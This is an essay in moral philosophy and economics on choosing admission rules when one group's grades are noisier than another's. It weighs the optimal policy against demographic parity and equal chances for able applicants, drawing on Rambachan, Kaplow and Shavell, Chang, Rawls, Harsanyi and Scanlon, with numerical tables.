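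The optimal policy has the lowest expected undesert, so the university should keep its bars of 2 and 3. This conclusion requires that wrongful rejections and wrongful admissions of the same size count equally, but it doesn't depend on how undesert weighs large mistakes against small ones. At a grade exactly on the bar, an applicant's ability is as likely to be some distance above 1 as the same distance below it. The two bars therefore also produce the fewest mistakes, and they would still be the best choice if one squared the size of each mistake.

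Hertweck and colleagues would dispute the third premise. They argue that no real system reaches the ideal, so one must also ask how the departures from it are spread between groups. They would treat the higher undesert of applicants with noisy grades as a sign of structural injustice.

If the university has room for everyone worth admitting, it can equalise undeserved outcomes between the groups only by harming the group with accurate grades. When places are scarce, however, it can shift mistakes from one group to the other, so it has to decide how to share them.

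### Changing the weights and leaving the prediction alone

Economists usually express such a view through weights. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, imagine a planner who fills a limited number of places and cares about both results and equality between groups. The planner maximises

$$\sum_{g,x}\psi_g\,\theta(g,x)\,t(g,x)\,P(g,x),$$

where $P(g,x)$ is the share of people in group $g$ with inputs $x$, $t(g,x)$ is their chance of admission, and $\theta(g,x)$ is the outcome expected from admitting them. The weight $\psi_g$ expresses how much the planner values good outcomes for that group.

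The best rule ranks people by $\psi_g\,\theta(g,x)$ and admits from the top. The weights $\psi_g$ affect the ranking but not the estimate of $\theta$. A planner who cares a lot about equality therefore wants the same prediction as one who doesn't care about it, and both want it to use every informative input, including group membership. Rambachan and colleagues call this equity irrelevance. It rules out adding noise to accurate grades, because that destroys information the planner could use.

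Suppose half of the university's applicants have noisy grades, and the university can admit 6 percent of all applicants and values each admission by the student's ability. As before, "able" means an ability above 1. The table shows the results for three weights.

| Weight on the group with noisy grades | Admitted, accurate grades | Admitted, noisy grades | Able applicants admitted, accurate grades | Able applicants admitted, noisy grades | Able students per 2,000 applicants |
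|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optimal without extra weight) | 7.9% | 4.2% | 33% | 16% | 77 |
| 1.22 (equal rates) | 6.0% | 6.0% | 26% | 21% | 76 |
| 1.33 (equal chances for the able) | 5.2% | 6.8% | 24% | 24% | 75 |

Moving from the first row to the last means the university admits two fewer able students, out of about 120 admitted. The chances of admission for able applicants with noisy grades rise by half.

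In the original example, with room for everyone, weights of this kind would not move the university's bars of 2 and 3. Admitting a student is worth the student's ability minus 1, and multiplying that value by a positive weight such as 1.33 doesn't change its sign. To reach demographic parity, the university would have to add a bonus of about 0.18 for each admission from the group with noisy grades, which means valuing these students' presence as well as their achievements. Rambachan and colleagues mention an earlier model that valued the composition of the class directly.

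The approach assumes that people agree on which outcome matters, as Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a health care program that predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were, and so produced large racial disparities. If people agree on the outcome but the planner has a poor measure of it, the planner can predict the measure and then correct the prediction using beliefs about how the measure relates to the outcome. But if the hospital wants to save money and its patients want to be well, correcting the data will not settle which prediction to make.

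The argument also does not determine how much weight the university should give to equality. It concerns how to act on a concern for equality, and all three rows of the table are compatible with it.

### Can fairness leave everyone worse off?

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell think that fairness should have no weight of its own. Their argument uses the Pareto principle, that one policy is better than another if everyone is better off under it. Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, define a notion of fairness as a principle that depends at least partly on something other than people's well-being. They then imagine people who all face the same risks and prospects, so that everyone prefers the same rule. Following a principle that depends on something else must sometimes lead to a different rule, which leaves everyone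 worse off.

Their numerical example compares a negligence rule for car accidents, under which only drivers at fault pay, with strict liability, under which any driver who causes harm pays. Suppose well-being is 100 under negligence and 90 under strict liability, and an analyst gives negligence an extra 5 points for fairness. If administrative costs reduce well-being under negligence to 88, everyone is better off with strict liability. The analyst still chooses negligence, because 88 plus 5 is more than 90.

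In the university case, this argument counts against valuing equality between groups for its own sake. If the university adds noise to the accurate grades, applicants who don't yet know whether their own grades will be accurate or noisy all face a lower chance of admission, and the university gets weaker students. A strict egalitarian may still see something good in the result. But the Pareto principle doesn't rank the three rows of the table above, because moving down a row helps one group and hurts the other.

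Real applicants know their group, so one might object that they are never in this symmetrical position. Kaplow and Shavell answer that rules should be judged from the position of people who don't yet know their luck. They add that one can construct cases where everyone ends up equally placed, for instance if each driver causes one accident and suffers one.

*The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang, 2000) makes a more serious objection. A theory can choose the fairest option unless everybody prefers another one. Such a theory depends on more than well-being, yet never conflicts with the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell complained that it would let a tiny saving outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replied that this happens only when everyone agrees to give up the fairer option, and that people should be free to waive a right.

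Chang's theory gives up continuity, which prevents a tiny change in well-being from reversing a ranking, and independence, which prevents the ranking of two options from depending on whether a third is feasible. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defend such conditions on the grounds that most philosophers would accept them. The dispute is therefore about whether a reasonable view of fairness must satisfy these conditions, and Chang seems right that logic alone doesn't require it to.

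Kaplow and Shavell's argument does not apply to many concerns about distribution. They exempt views that depend only on how well off each person is, even if those views give more weight to gains for the badly off. Their definition of "well-being" also includes people's feelings for others, so distress at an unfair rule counts as a loss of well-being for whoever feels it.

### Priority for the worse-off group

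*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* states three such views as tests for decision rules. *Maximin* chooses the rule under which the worst-off group does best. *Prioritarianism* maximises a weighted total in which that group counts for more. *Sufficientarianism* requires every group to reach a threshold.

If we measure how well off a group is by its undesert, the group with noisy grades is worse off. Maximin then ranks the optimal policy equal to the one that adds noise to accurate grades, since both leave that group at 0.074, the lowest figure possible. *Original position arguments* reports a similar criticism of maximin by the economist Amartya Sen, and a repair that others proposed, which is to compare the next worst-off when the worst-off do equally well under two policies. With this repair, maximin selects the optimal policy. So does prioritarianism, whatever the weights, because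 the optimal policy minimises undesert in each group. A sufficientarian who sets the limit on undesert at 0.075 would accept both policies, and one who sets it at 0.07 would reject every realisable policy.

The verdict changes if one measures a group's position by its members' chance of getting in. With unlimited room, maximin would admit everyone. With places for 6 percent, it selects equal rates. If only the chances of able applicants count, it selects the last row of the table, where both groups have a 24 percent chance. The principle is the same throughout, so the verdict depends mostly on the choice of measure.

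*Measuring the right thing* (2025) discusses Buijsman's attempt to make that choice in advance. Buijsman applies John Rawls's theory of justice to a bank and judges a lending program by the financial position of the marginalised group. The advantage of this measure is that it treats a loan someone can't repay as a harm, whereas measuring approvals alone would count it as a benefit.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) objects to the absolute priority that maximin gives to the worst-off. He imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under maximin, the doctor gives the drug to the cancer patient because that patient is worse off. Prioritarianism avoids this result if its weights are moderate, but someone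 has to choose the weights.

### Choosing without knowing one's group

Rawls and Harsanyi both tried to derive a rule from the choice people would make behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own position in society, but they reached different rules. Harsanyi's chooser assigns an equal probability to being anyone and maximises expected utility, which means choosing the rule with the highest average utility. Rawls's chooser assigns no probabilities and picks the rule that makes the worst position as good as possible.

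Suppose the university's utility covers all the effects of an admission on everyone, including the student. With room for everyone and groups of equal size, the average utility per applicant is 0.017 under the optimal policy, 0.016 under demographic parity, 0.010 with added noise and zero if the university admits nobody. Harsanyi's rule therefore selects the optimal policy. Rawls's rule compares the groups' positions and gives the same answer as maximin, so it also selects the optimal policy if undesert is the measure. The parties behind Rawls's veil are not envious, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. They care only about how much they have themselves, and would gain nothing from making accurate grades worse.

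The rules come apart when places are scarce. Consider an able applicant who doesn't know which group she will belong to.

| Rule | Average chance of admission | Chance in the less favoured group |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal without extra weight | 24.3% | 16% |
| Equal rates | 24.0% | 21% |
| Equal chances for the able | 23.6% | 24% |

Harsanyi's chooser picks the first rule and gains less than one percentage point, while Rawls's chooser picks the last rule and raises the worse chance by about eight points.

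Ordinary caution can't explain the difference here. She either gets a place or doesn't, so if she maximises expected utility, only her overall chance matters. To prefer the last rule, she must care about how chances are shared between the groups. This supports Moehler's argument in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018) that the two men disagreed more about moral ideals than about the theory of rational choice. On this reading, Harsanyi's equal probabilities express impersonal concern for everyone, whereas Rawls's refusal to use them reflects autonomy and reciprocity.

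Harsanyi treated this as a question of rationality. In his example, someone must choose between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under maximin, that person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is, because the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death. Rawls accepted that maximin suits only some situations. His theory also concerned a society's basic institutions, so applying it to one university's admissions goes beyond what he set out to defend.

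The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a position in between, a weighted form of utilitarianism that also relies on a version of Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances. Weithman replies that this assumption is untenable for the question of distribution Rawls posed.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

Rules based on totals allow many small benefits to outweigh a large loss to one person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this in *Contractualism and utilitarianism* (in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams, 1982). On his view, a policy is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. On the usual reading, this means comparing the strongest complaint that any single person has against each option, without adding complaints together.

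When there is room for everyone, an applicant with noisy grades and an ability of 2 has a 24 percent chance of admission under the optimal policy and a 38 percent chance under demographic parity. Demographic parity also admits more weak students, and someone has to bear the resulting burden. If the university spreads that burden over thousands of people, none of them has a complaint as strong as the applicant's, so Scanlon's test favours demographic parity among the four policies in the noisy-grade table. It would favour the optimal policy if the weak students themselves suffered badly, say by leaving with debts and no degree.

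When places are scarce, other applicants bear the cost. These are the chances of people with an ability of 2.

| Rule | Accurate grades | Noisy grades |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal without extra weight | 50% | 24% |
| Equal rates | 42% | 31% |
| Equal chances for the able | 38% | 34% |

If the strength of a person's complaint is measured by how much lower their chance is than under their best alternative, equal rates are the best choice. The largest loss under that rule is 8 points, compared with 10 under the first rule and 12 under the last. If people with worse prospects have stronger complaints, the last rule is the best choice, because the applicant with noisy grades has the lower chance even under that rule.

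A critic may doubt that people's complaints can be based on their chances. Once the university has sent its decisions, every able applicant who is rejected has lost the same thing, so the test can't distinguish between the policies. A defender can answer that the university chooses its policy before anyone knows the results, so it has to justify the policy by the prospects it gives people. This answer is plausible, but it moves Scanlon's view closer to choice behind a veil, where numbers and probabilities matter again.

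### When intuition rejects every option

Since the principles conflict, one might test them against judgments about cases. Philosophers call this method *reflective equilibrium*. One adjusts principles to fit firm judgments, and gives up weaker judgments that conflict with good principles, until the principles and judgments agree. Jørgensen and colleagues use this method to test definitions of fairness.

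They report knowing of no case in which their approach recommends an intuitively unfair policy while another definition would pick a fair one. That is useful evidence when at least one of the available policies is fair. In the noisy-grade case, however, they consider all four policies open to objection, so any approach would pass this test, and asking whether each policy is fair doesn't help choose between them.

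Comparative judgments are more informative. Most people who dislike both the optimal policy and the added noise would still say the noise is worse, since it helps nobody. A policy of admitting nobody fails for the same reason. That leaves the optimal policy, demographic parity, or something between the two.

Varying the example can narrow the gap further. If the noise grew until grades gave almost no information about ability, equal rates would mean admitting people nearly at random from one group, and support for equal rates would probably fall. If places were scarce and equal rates meant losing one able student in 77, support would probably rise. Someone who makes both judgments accepts that fairness between groups can justify a small loss but not a large one. That rules out both strict parity and the view that equality never justifies a loss, but it doesn't settle how large a loss is acceptable.

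Rawls thought that a theory's failure in a few cases didn't refute it. Harsanyi quotes him as saying that the question is which view is "the best approximation overall". Harsanyi replied that cases where two theories agree can't help us choose between them, so the unusual cases where they differ deserve the most attention. He also distinguished counterexamples to a theory's details from counterexamples to its basic principle. Both points apply to policies for poor data. The optimal policy and its rivals differ most when the data are worst, which is also when people's intuitions are least settled.

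Judgments about a policy may also depend on a person's relation to it. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) examines programs that give some groups priority for scarce public resources. A planner may find the resulting disparities acceptable because they look small in the totals, while the people affected experience them differently. If so, a university that consults only its own staff will reach an equilibrium that applicants don't share.

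Reflection can therefore rank some unfair policies above others, but it may leave several unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls's theory has no formula for some conflicts between basic liberties. Reasonable people will weigh those liberties differently, and a legislature or court has to decide, perhaps wrongly. A university could similarly let a body that includes applicants' representatives choose between the remaining policies.

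### Does it matter who caused the gap?

So far we have taken the noisy grades as given. Suppose one university inherited its exam from a national board, while another designed a cheap exam that it knew would be less accurate for one group. The two universities have the same applicants, grades and probabilities. If we judge policies only by their effects this year, we must recommend the same policy to both.

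*Corrective justice* leads to a different conclusion. Kaplow and Shavell describe it as the view that a person who wrongfully injures another should compensate them, whatever the further effects on well-being. With room for everyone, the second university could make amends by lowering its bar to the level that gives demographic parity. This would reduce its utility by 3.7 for every thousand applicants with noisy grades. It seems reasonable to ask the institution that caused the problem to accept that loss.

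The argument is weaker when places are scarce. With equal rates, about nine additional able applicants get in per thousand in the group with noisy grades, but ten able applicants per thousand in the group with accurate grades lose their places. The university would be compensating the first group by taking places from people who had no part in designing the exam. Funding a better exam or extra places would be more suitable compensation.

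Kaplow and Shavell would give the cause of a gap no weight in itself, but they could still care about it for the sake of incentives. A university that expects to be held responsible for the gaps it creates has a reason to design a better exam.

The cost of closing the gap also matters because it affects which policies are available. For a university that must use this year's grades, the optimal policy may be the best there is. A university that could retest everyone next week for a small fee can't defend the two bars by saying that no fairer policy exists. Calling a policy "the best for the data at hand" treats the data as fixed, but often the decision maker chose which data to collect.

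An expensive test is a harder case because it may cost the university more than the university gains from it and still double an able applicant's chance of admission. How much the university should pay for her benefit depends on how much weight it owes her interests. If the university caused the gap, that is a good reason to give her interests more weight.

Chang's theory suggests that this year's bar could depend on whether the university can provide a better exam next year. He allows the ranking of two options to depend on a third if people are entitled to the third. If applicants are entitled to an accurate exam that the university could provide, they might agree to wait for it in return for a lower bar now. The case for the lower bar is weaker if no accurate exam is possible, because applicants then have no entitlement to waive.

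### Facts, costs and principles

Some of these disagreements are about facts. A university can investigate how noisy the grades are, how many places there are and what a better exam would cost, all of which affect the choice. It can also find out what happens to students who get in with an ability below 1. If most of them graduate a little late, lowering the bar harms few people. But if many drop out in debt, applicants with noisy grades may themselves prefer the higher bar.

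Others are about what counts as a cost to a person. Undesert counts the correct rejection of a weak applicant as no loss, even though the applicant may be bitterly disappointed. Patty and Penn (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* that people don't always want an accurate decision. A defendant who is likely to reoffend would still prefer a low risk score, and a college applicant may simply want to get in.

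Patty and Penn propose a standard based on these wishes. A rule is *envy-free* if nobody, before the decision, would rather belong to the other group. They show that an envy-free rule must have equal error rates when people in both groups want the same things and the decision is yes or no. The university's two bars are not envy-free, because an applicant with an ability of 2 would rather be in the group with accurate grades. Adding noise to those grades would remove the envy, but it wouldn't improve anyone's chances in the group that felt it. How one judges that policy depends partly on whether envy is itself a harm or only a sign that someone's prospects are poor. Surveying applicants about what they want can't settle which of those wants the university should satisfy.

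The remaining disagreements are about moral principle. Harsanyi and Rawls could accept every figure in the table of three rules, and agree that a place at the university is the only thing at stake for applicants. They would still choose different rules, because Harsanyi adds up everyone's prospects and Rawls gives priority to the worst. Corrective justice and Kaplow and Shavell's view also conflict on principle in the case of a university that knowingly chose a poor exam. More accurate grades would not resolve either disagreement, but they would make the choice matter less, because all three rules would set the same bar for everyone if both groups' grades were equally accurate.
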